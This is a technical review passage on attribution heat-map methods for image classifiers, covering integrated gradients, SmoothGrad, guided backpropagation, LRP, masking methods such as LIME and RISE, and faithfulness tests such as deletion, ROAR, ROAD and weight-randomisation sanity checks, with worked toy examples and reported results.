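Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and scores near zero, and consider black a natural choice for object recognition. They note that pure noise would also work, but that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, instead defend an all-zero input, arguing that pixel values are implicitly measured from zero, much as we measure a car's speed against the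 road. They add that black is not neutral for the network, since an object detector given a black image still outputs boxes and class scores. The attributions therefore explain only the difference from those outputs.

The analogy with speed seems weak, because what zero means depends partly on how the image is encoded. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, subtracted the average training image before feeding photographs to their network, so an input of all zeros represented that average image, not a black one. But alternatives to black can also neglect parts of a photograph. A blurred baseline hardly differs from the photograph in smooth areas such as clear sky, so those areas get little credit. It is probably best to treat the baseline as part of the question, and to choose black only for a comparison with darkness.

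### Gradient times input

A cheaper method multiplies each pixel's value by its derivative:

attributionᵢ = xᵢ × ∂score/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives each input's exact contribution to a weighted sum, as in Ancona and colleagues' example of the two investments. For a CNN, this is the same as integrated gradients with a zero baseline and a single step, with the gradient taken at the photograph itself. It therefore assigns zero to any pixel whose value is zero, as integrated gradients does with that baseline. It also doesn't correct for saturation. For the small network at x = 2, it gives 2 × 0 = 0.

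Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values usually gives a sharper map than the gradient alone, but some of that sharpness comes from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. Integrated gradients has the same problem because it multiplies by the difference between the image and a baseline image. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, recommend comparing each map with a version that leaves out the multiplication. An outline that disappears without the multiplication came from the photograph.

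### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues deal with the jumping derivatives by averaging. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph, computes the gradient map M, and repeats this n times:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends averaging the gradients over about 50 noisy copies of the image, using noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range. It reports little further change with more copies. In the zigzag example, averaging would cancel the slopes of 5 and −5, and the pixel would go dark, as it should.

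This works only if the average keeps the signs. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed network, whose score for an image is the average score over noisy copies of it. SmoothGrad therefore measures the sensitivity of that smoothed network. If the software drops the signs before averaging, the zigzag pixel gets 5 instead of 0, and the map is no longer the gradient of any smoothed network. Many ImageNet maps omit the signs because the pictures look clearer without them, so it matters whether the software drops them before or after averaging.

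Adding noise doesn't fix saturation either. At x = 2, the small network's gradient stays at zero unless a noisy copy falls below 1, which almost never happens with a standard deviation of 0.2. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.62% of the remaining speckle to copies whose pixel values fall outside the valid range. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), which deals with weather forecasting, finds that noise in a CNN's input also shifts the pattern in the map. A plain average of the maps may therefore blur real detail along with the speckle.

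### Changing the backward pass

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation produce cleaner pictures by changing how the gradient is calculated. A backward pass carries a signal from the class score down through the layers. Ordinary backpropagation lets the signal through a ReLU if the ReLU's input was positive when the network processed the photograph. Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to show what excites a given feature map, lets the signal through if the signal itself is positive, whatever the ReLU's input was. Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), requires both the input and the signal to be positive.

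| ReLU's input | Signal from above | Ordinary gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation removes every path on which a response lowers the output. The resulting map often shows eyes, fur and edges clearly. Smilkov and colleagues found its maps the sharpest of the four gradient methods they compared, although it tended to fail on images with uniform backgrounds.

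It is unclear what the drawing measures. Springenberg and colleagues state that neither method computes a true gradient. In the one-ReLU network at x = 0.5, raising x raises the score, and the true gradient is 1. But x raises the score by reducing a quantity that the network subtracts, so the signal at the ReLU is −1. Guided backpropagation blocks that signal and gives x a value of 0. It can also give a nonzero value to an input that has no effect. If a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), its output is always 0, but guided backpropagation blocks the negative half, keeps the positive half and gives any positive x a value of 1.

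So a reader can't answer any of the four questions from the picture. At best it shows patterns that activated the filters supporting a class, and the evidence that it depends on the class is weak. In photographs with two objects, Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation was the worst of the four methods at separating them, and its maps barely change when researchers replace the trained weights with random ones. Samek and colleagues note a further weakness of deconvolution, which uses information about the particular photograph only at the pooling layers, so in a network without pooling it shows features that are typical on average.

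### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) drops gradients and works more like bookkeeping. It starts with the class score as the total "relevance" and passes it down layer by layer, aiming to keep the total the same. A common rule divides each unit's relevance Rⱼ among the units below it according to what they fed in:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε · sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ)) ] × Rⱼ

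Here zᵢⱼ is the response of lower unit i times its weight into unit j. If two lower units feed 3 and 1 into a unit with relevance 8, they get relevances of 6 and 2.

The small constant ε in the denominator keeps the shares of relevance from becoming very large when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. A larger ε shrinks the shares further but loses more of the relevance. Suppose the inputs are 3 and −2.9 and the relevance is 1. Without ε, the denominator is 0.1 and the shares are 30 and −29. With ε = 0.9, the shares are 3 and −2.9, but they total only 0.1, so nine tenths of the relevance is lost.

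The ε-rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is meant to measure how much each pixel contributed to the class score, including evidence against the class. Ancona and colleagues proved that if all the non-linear steps in a network are ReLUs and ε is negligible, this rule gives the same result as gradient times input. For many standard CNNs, it therefore adds nothing to gradient times input, which needs less computation, and it has the same problems with zero-valued pixels and saturation. The proof doesn't cover LRP rules that treat positive and negative inputs differently.

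DeepLIFT, a similar method, tracks differences from a baseline. It replaces the slope of each ReLU with its average slope between the baseline and the photograph. In the one-ReLU network, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the average slope is 0.5 and x gets the full credit of 1. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates integrated gradients well with much less computation. The drawback of both LRP and DeepLIFT is that two networks with identical outputs for every possible image can get different maps if they compute those outputs differently. Gradients and integrated gradients avoid this problem because they depend only on the outputs.

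### A clean picture or a clear meaning

All these methods can be compared on the one-ReLU network, where the right answer is easy to see. With zero as the baseline, x is responsible for the whole score in both columns.

| Method | x = 0.5, score 0.5 | x = 2, score 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad with slight noise | about 1 | about 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5 | 0 |
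| LRP with a tiny ε | 0.5 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad are correct here as measures of sensitivity. Guided backpropagation, which produces the sharpest maps, is wrong on either reading at x = 0.5. Integrated gradients does best, but its maps of real photographs are speckled too. Ancona and colleagues found that, for a large ImageNet network, all the gradient-based methods they tested were poor at predicting even whether a pixel counted for or against the class.

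Summing attributions over regions can make the map easier to read, and the sums still describe contributions to the network's output. XRAI (Kapishnikov and colleagues) divides the photograph into overlapping segments along its visible edges, sums the integrated gradients in each, and adds segments to the map in order of their attribution per unit of area. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, both animals had pixels with positive and negative values for "cat", but the total was positive inside a box around the cat and negative inside one around the dog. The neat outlines come from the segmentation algorithm, so they don't show that the network used the object's shape.

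Much recent work keeps integrated gradients but changes the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds the image's dominant structures before its fine detail and reports cleaner maps. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) links random sampling of baselines to a weighting of the path, to reduce speckle and the artefacts of a black baseline. Any path from the baseline to the photograph preserves the total, but the split between pixels depends on the path. In the example where the output is the smaller of two inputs, raising the first input before the second gives all the credit to the second, and the reverse order gives it all to the first. Choosing a path because its maps look clean therefore means choosing between different attributions on appearance.

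Applied papers still use the older methods. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) uses integrated gradients with an all-black baseline image and 50 to 300 steps. *No Masks Needed* (2025) averages integrated gradients over noisy copies, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad with 5% to 20% noise and about 50 samples, close to the 2017 advice.

For CNNs, Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients, or a version averaged over many baselines, as the usual choice for pixel-level maps, and say that these maps are usually hard to read without adding SmoothGrad or XRAI. They also ask researchers to report the baseline, the path, the number of steps and whether the display drops the signs of the values, clips them or smooths them. Two maps labelled "integrated gradients" can look quite different for the same network and photograph, and without these details a reader can't tell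 why.

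## Hiding parts of the image, to make a map and to test one

Hiding part of a photograph and running the network again is a more direct way to find out whether that part mattered. Researchers use this operation, called masking, to make heat-maps and to test those made by any other method. In both cases something has to fill the hidden area, and the network's output depends on the fill as well as on what was removed.

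### Maps made by masking

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at each position. The resulting occlusion map shows where covering the image lowered that probability. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability and changed the network's top prediction to "tennis ball".

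The same experiment shows why a single feature map is a poor explanation of a prediction. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the prediction was most sensitive to the wheel.

The size of the square affects the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35, as a compromise between sharp and smooth results. Covering some places raised the score for "tiger cat", possibly because those places held evidence for other classes. Whatever its size, one square can't cover two distant pieces of evidence at once, so redundant cues such as the ear and the muzzle both look unimportant.

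*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which hides several regions at once. A segmentation algorithm first divides the photograph into superpixels, patches of similar colour or texture. LIME then hides random sets of superpixels, records the network's output for each masked image, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from the set of visible superpixels. Images closer to the original count for more in the fit. The map colours each superpixel according to its weight in the formula, for example in red or blue in *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases* (2020). *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used LIME's default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 masked images, out of about 10¹⁵ possible ones.

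The segmentation fixes the outlines on a LIME map before the network processes any masked images. If a superpixel joins half an ear to some of the background, both get the same colour. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) therefore compares several ways of segmenting document images.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid superpixels by averaging over random masks. RISE switches each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph, and shifts it by a random amount. It multiplies the photograph by the mask, which dims the hidden parts to black, and runs the network on the result. After thousands of masks, the value of the map at pixel λ is

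S(λ) ≈ 1/(N × E[M]) × Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

Here I is the photograph, Mᵢ is the i-th mask, N is the number of masks and f is the network's output for the class. E[M] is the average value of a mask, about one half in this case. The map is a sum of the masks, each weighted by how strongly the network still predicted the class. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that if the masks had only the values 0 and 1, S(λ) would be the average output over the masked images in which pixel λ was visible.

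LIME and RISE need only the network's outputs, not its weights or gradients. When a ResNet-50 detected a "cow" in a photograph of sheep, RISE's map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Both methods require a lot of computation. Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE with 4,000 masks per image for a VGG-16 and 8,000 for the ResNet-50, and the random sampling still left a noisy background in some maps.

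The toy network from earlier shows how the three approaches differ. An ear or a muzzle is enough for a score of 1, a second one adds nothing, and the grass adds 0.02. With three patches there are only eight possible masks, so the values can be exact:

| Method | Ear | Muzzle | Grass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask one patch at a time, record the drop | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Linear fit to all eight images, equally weighted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
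| Average score when the patch is visible (RISE) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.77 |

Masking one patch at a time colours only the grass, much as the gradient did. The linear fit recovers the contributions because the muzzle is hidden in half of the images, and in those the ear has its full effect. LIME's own weighting favours images close to the original, most of which still show the muzzle, so it would give the ear less than 0.5. RISE gives the grass 0.77 because most of the masked images still show an ear or a muzzle. Only the differences between RISE values are informative, and rescaling the map for display would turn the 0.77 into 0.

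A related group of methods searches for one best mask, and so produces a region where these methods produce graded colours.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two tests of faithfulness that are now widely used. The deletion test, which the wafer study used, removes pixels from the image, starting with those that are brightest on the map, and a small area under the probability curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should rise quickly, so a large area is better.

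Suppose one map of the toy network ranks the patches ear, muzzle, grass, and another ranks them ear, grass, muzzle. The table gives scores instead of probabilities, with masked patches filled with zeros.

| Test and order | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion: ear, muzzle, grass | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.517 |
| Deletion: ear, grass, muzzle | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.843 |
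| Insertion: ear, muzzle, grass | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.837 |
| Insertion: ear, grass, muzzle | 0 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.843 |

Averaging each pair of neighbouring scores gives 1.02, 0.52 and 0.01, and the average of these three numbers is the first area, 0.517.

The first map is much better by deletion, but the second is slightly better by insertion. A map scores well on deletion if it marks all the evidence, so that nothing is left to support the prediction once that evidence is removed, and well on insertion if it marks some evidence that is enough to support the prediction. A map can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other without any error in the measurement.

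On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, RISE did best on both the deletion and insertion tests. Its deletion area, where lower is better, was 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for a sliding square. Its insertion area, where higher is better, was 0.727, against 0.694, 0.677 and 0.662 for the same three methods. But RISE finds important pixels by blacking out parts of the image, and the deletion test replaces pixels with a constant value, so the deletion test suits RISE.

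### Lost evidence or a strange picture

A photograph with many patches greyed out is unlike anything in the training data. If the probability falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the grey patches themselves.

The fill can also create evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if the pixels restored to a plain canvas form an oval, the network may classify the image as a balloon. They chose a blurred canvas for insertion because it avoids creating such sharp edges, and because it gave every method a higher score. For deletion they kept a constant colour, since a good network can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* instead fills the hole with realistic content from a generative model. The picture is more natural, but the result then also depends on what the generative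 model produces, which might include the evidence the mask was supposed to remove.

The fill can greatly affect the result. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. This cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the pictures, so the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such damaged images.

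### Retraining: ROAR

Hooker and colleagues turned this observation into a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the image's pixels where the map is brightest with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. They repeat this for several fractions of the pixels, from 10% to 90%, with five training runs for each. A larger fall in accuracy means that the method was better at finding informative pixels. As controls, they also remove random pixels and the pixels that a simple edge detector picks out.

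The best-known gradient methods did poorly. On three photo collections and at every fraction removed, removing the pixels marked by the plain gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing random ones. Without retraining, all three had appeared to work. Averaging with SmoothGrad didn't help. Only two of its variants clearly beat the random control: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy gradients.

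But ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, which isn't the network that the maps explain. Suppose the original network recognised dogs by their ears, and a faithful map led ROAR to remove every ear. The new network could learn to use muzzles instead, and the map would score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network changes and that cues can be redundant. They reply that accuracy should drop abruptly once the last redundant cue is gone, which removing several different fractions of the pixels ought to reveal. That seems right, but the test measures how much information the pixels held about the label, and the original network may have used only part of it.

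A second objection is that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels to predict the class, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, removing the pixels that a good map marks as important leaves a hole on the same side as the object. The retrained network can then tell the class from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

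Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the image after filling. The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is what the mask alone reveals about the class, and the third is what the mask would add to the filled image. If the holes are visible, the filled image already contains the mask, so the third term is zero and everything the mask reveals about the class counts towards the left side. If the fill hides the holes well, the last two terms roughly cancel.

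### Filling from the neighbours: ROAD

Rong and colleagues therefore designed a fill that makes the holes hard to detect. In their test, ROAD (remove and debias), each missing pixel gets a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. With this fill, the rankings of methods were much more consistent whether the test removed the most or the least important pixels first, two orders that had often given contradictory results. Retraining also made little difference, so ROAD skips it, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

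The results of both tests, however, depend on the shape of the mask. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels from photographs of birds without using any information about the network. One removed single pixels at random, and the other removed one random rectangle of the same total area. With half of each photograph removed, the retrained network was right 71.0% of the time with scattered pixels and 28.2% with the rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. ROAR would therefore score the random rectangle as a far better explanation, because removing it reduced accuracy more.

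Song and colleagues then slightly smoothed the maps from a range of methods. Smoothing uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but a Gaussian blur still improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78, though some of the differences were small. Another filter, which replaces each value with the largest nearby value, improved the two scores in 74 and 76 comparisons respectively.

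They also prove that a map can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the network. Suppose images have two pixels, the label always equals the first one, and a map marks whichever pixel a given network uses. Replacing this map with one that always marks the first pixel improves the score, because ROAR then always removes the pixel that determines the label. But the new map is the same for every network, so it contains no information about which pixel a given network uses.

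*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same effect, this time working against its own method. On ROAR with small CIFAR-10 photographs, the method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, and about as well once its maps were smoothed.

ROAD probably shares the bias because it fills in missing pixels from their neighbours. A single missing pixel can be estimated well this way, so removing it destroys almost no information, but a pixel in the middle of a large hole has no intact neighbours to copy. The bias may also explain part of the lead that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad had in the original ROAR study. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

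### Tests that disagree with one another

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, asked whether such tests are consistent. They used one CNN trained on CIFAR-10, four kinds of map, and an edge detector as a control. When they removed the pixels ranked most important first and filled them with the average colour, gradient times input did best. When they filled them with random colours, DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, did best. When they removed the least important pixels first, where the probability should stay high for as long as possible, the order roughly reversed, with the edge detector among the best and gradient times input last.

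Different tests of the same maps hardly agreed either. One test changes a single pixel at a time and correlates the effect with the map. Across images, its results correlated at between 0 and 0.34 with those of the most-important-first test, and slightly negatively with those of the least-important-first test.

The worst result for someone deciding whether to trust the map of one photograph is that a test can rank the methods quite differently from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if a test ranks the methods in the same order for every image and 0 if the agreement is no better than chance. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest alpha they found was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37. So a method that scores best on average over 10,000 images can easily be a poor choice for the next one. They stress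 that they studied one network and that their results show what can happen but not what always happens.

Some of the disagreement is systematic. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, tested six methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. These are the areas for a ResNet-50:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
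| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.062 | 0.237 |
| LRP | 0.076 | 0.440 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.168 |
| Occlusion | 0.107 | 0.255 |
| RISE | 0.132 | 0.499 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.165 | 0.492 |

The coarse maps, RISE and Grad-CAM, are the best two on insertion and the worst two on deletion. Integrated gradients is best on deletion and second worst on insertion. RISE also had a worse deletion score than occlusion here, although it had beaten occlusion with a sliding square in the tests by Petsiuk and colleagues. Vandersmissen and Oramas suspect that the maps' sparsity causes the difference between insertion and deletion rankings. That makes sense, since changing scattered pixels can alter a network's output more than the evidence in them warrants, while restoring scattered pixels to a blank image doesn't produce a recognisable object. A researcher who reports only one of these tests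 can make either kind of map look better.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) varied only the fill in the deletion test. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, but its accuracy was only 57%. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines them with learned weights called attention, so the results may not carry over to CNNs. The researchers compared four kinds of masking: an extreme black, an extreme white, the lowest brightness in the scan, and attention masking, which leaves the patch out of the network's computation.

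With the extreme black fill, the deletion areas of all the methods lay between 0.346 and 0.358, and random masking scored 0.355. The test didn't separate good maps from random ones, probably because the fill alone was enough to disrupt the network. With attention masking, random order scored 0.512, HiResCAM 0.417, and both Grad-CAM and a transformer method called Gradient Attention Rollout 0.336. The same two methods came top with all four fills and only swapped places, and the fill mainly affected whether their lead was visible. This is a little more reassuring than Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on the fill.

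Attention masking avoids the fill problem, but an ordinary CNN has no direct equivalent, because its filters always need some value at every position.

### Better aim is not better faithfulness

Localisation scores avoid fills by comparing the map with an outline that people have drawn. The simplest is the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest point of the map falls on the object. In medical images the target is usually a lesion. Draelos and Carin pointed out that a faithful map loses points whenever the network relies on the background. Vandersmissen and Oramas found that pointing-game scores were similar for nearly all the methods and had no real connection with the other measures.

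A map can get a high localisation score without any input from the network. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online product reviews and tested maps meant to show the evidence for its verdicts. They included three trivial maps that ignore the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre and an edge map. On 200 photographs that an AI tool had partly edited, the edge map scored highest in the pointing game, with 65.0%. Occlusion, the best real method with usable maps for all the photographs, scored 60.5%, and the central blob scored 56.0%. On a measure of how well a map ranks edited pixels above unedited ones, the best method scored 0.466 and the central blob 0.462. The blob does well because large edits are nearly always near the middle.

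The same study also tested faithfulness by blurring the highlighted regions and recording the drop in the detector's score. Of 17 maps, 12 beat random noise on the edited photographs and 8 did on 60 fully generated ones. The 17 included two trivial maps, the blob and the edge map, which did not beat noise on either set. RISE and occlusion had the largest leads, but they work by masking, as the test does, and they took about 15 and 45 seconds per map. No version of Grad-CAM beat random noise, but the detector uses a transformer, so this is weak evidence about Grad-CAM on CNNs.

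Methods that did well on one kind of score often did poorly on the other. Occlusion came second on faithfulness for the edited photographs but scored only 0.256 on ranking the edited pixels. Another method did better than random noise on faithfulness for both sets of photographs but worse at finding the edit.

An earlier version of the detector had classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and with that version no map beat random noise. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the network as well as the test. On the earlier version, Kuturin and colleagues also replaced the blur with the average colour, and the advantage of their superpixel-based maps reversed. They did not repeat that check on the better detector.

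In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a CNN to give better-localised maps also makes the maps more faithful. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell three types of brain tumour apart on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, once normally and once with an extra training goal. This goal rewards the network if its Grad-CAM map moves with the image when the image is flipped or cropped. It doesn't use the tumour outlines.

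| Measure | Normal training | With the extra goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map's brightness inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores improved, while one faithfulness score got better, one got worse and one stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the spread between the five groups of patients used for testing. Because the scores come from two different networks, part of any difference may reflect how well each network handles masked images rather than the quality of its maps. The study therefore shows that localisation improved without a consistent improvement in faithfulness, but it doesn't show that faithfulness stayed the same.

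Earlier research found that networks can predict the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the slices outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, both networks were right more than 94% of the time, but the brightest point of the map was on the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases. Grad-CAM could have failed, or it could have accurately shown that the networks use something other than the tumour, and a localisation score isn't enough to determine which.

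A crisp map can also be less faithful than a vague one. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small CNN to recognise 38 hand signs and compared Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM maps on 200 test photographs. The Grad-CAM++ maps were compact and closely followed the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little of the surroundings.

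| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average loss of confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | not measured |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.40% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.71% |

Both maps scored clearly better than the random order, and Grad-CAM, the vaguer of the two, scored best on every measure. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network uses the whole hand, and that a map of just the fingers therefore leaves out evidence. The last column is the weakest support for this, because it comes from multiplying the photograph by the map, which blacks out nearly everything when the map is compact. Insertion may also favour broad maps, as it did on ImageNet. But deletion favoured the finer maps on ImageNet, and Grad-CAM still scored better on deletion in this study.

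## Tests that randomise the network or slightly alter the image

Masking tests have to damage the image, and their results depend on the kind of damage. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking how the map responds when they change the network, or when they change the image too little to matter. A faithful map should change when the network changes and stay the same when nothing the network uses has changed.

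### Randomising the weights

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness without using any network, yet its output can look much like a heat-map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested which heat-map methods depend on the network at all. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and recomputed the map for the same photograph. If the map stays the same, it can't be explaining anything the network learned.

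They did this in steps on Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet. They began with the final layer, which produces the class scores, and worked down through 17 stages until every weight was random. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. They also tested smaller networks on MNIST handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.

Four measures compared the maps before and after. Two were rank correlations between pixel values, one using signed values and one using absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. The fourth compared the directions of the edges in the two maps.

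The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was randomised, so Adebayo and colleagues count these methods as passing. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, stayed the same however much of the network was random.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomisation. The correlation between the maps before and after randomisation stayed high when signs were ignored, but dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when signs were included. The surviving outline comes largely from the photograph, because both methods multiply by pixel values. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues left out that multiplication, the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation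 was about half as high.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM, its Inception maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation. This may only be because smooth blobs resemble one another patch by patch, but it makes the difference between passing and failing less clear than later citations suggest.

### Training on shuffled labels

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network on them. The network could only memorise these labels, so although it reached more than 95% accuracy on the training pictures, it did no better than guessing on new ones. A map that looks the same for this network and one trained on the correct labels can't be showing how pictures relate to their labels.

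The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps again changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into separate patches. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit. Integrated gradients and gradient times input also kept the digit recognisable, although the signs of their values changed. Someone who saw only one of these maps could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

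### Where the edges come from

Part of the resemblance to an edge detector comes from the convolution itself. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The filter covers each pixel from nine positions, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the ReLU is on. In a uniform area the nine ReLUs are all on or all off, so neighbouring pixels get the same value. Near an edge some are on and some are off, so the value differs. The edges therefore appear in the map whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues suggest something similar may happen in deeper networks.

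Guided backpropagation goes further and approximately redraws the image, as Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved for networks with random weights. Take a patch of two pixels with values 1 and 0, and four filters with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond positively to the patch, and the average of their weights is (1, 0), which is the patch itself. With many random filters the same holds approximately, because the filters that respond to a patch tend to resemble it. Guided backpropagation adds up the weights of the filters that responded, and it counts only positive signals from the layers above, so they don't cancel. The sum is roughly the patch, and the patches together give the image:

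guided backpropagation map for class k ≈ x

Here x is the rescaled input image. About a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to keep the error below 0.1. The plain gradient also includes negative signals, which are as common as positive ones when the weights are random, so it gives only noise. Deconvolution also gives noise in the simplest network, but behaves much like guided backpropagation once the network has max pooling.

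The class k doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the map would be the same for every class. Nie and colleagues found nearly the same result in a trained VGG-16. For a photograph of a tabby cat, guided backpropagation produced almost the same map for the top class as for classes picked at random, while the plain gradient changed greatly. The proof covers only random weights. Trained filters respond to a narrower range of patterns, and the guided map of the cat left out some of the background.

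### When two correct maps look alike

A map can also change little after the network is randomised because it was accurate both before and after. An MNIST picture contains only a digit on an empty background, so a trained network uses the digit and a random one also responds mainly to it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can therefore fail the original tests because of a property of the task rather than a flaw in the method.

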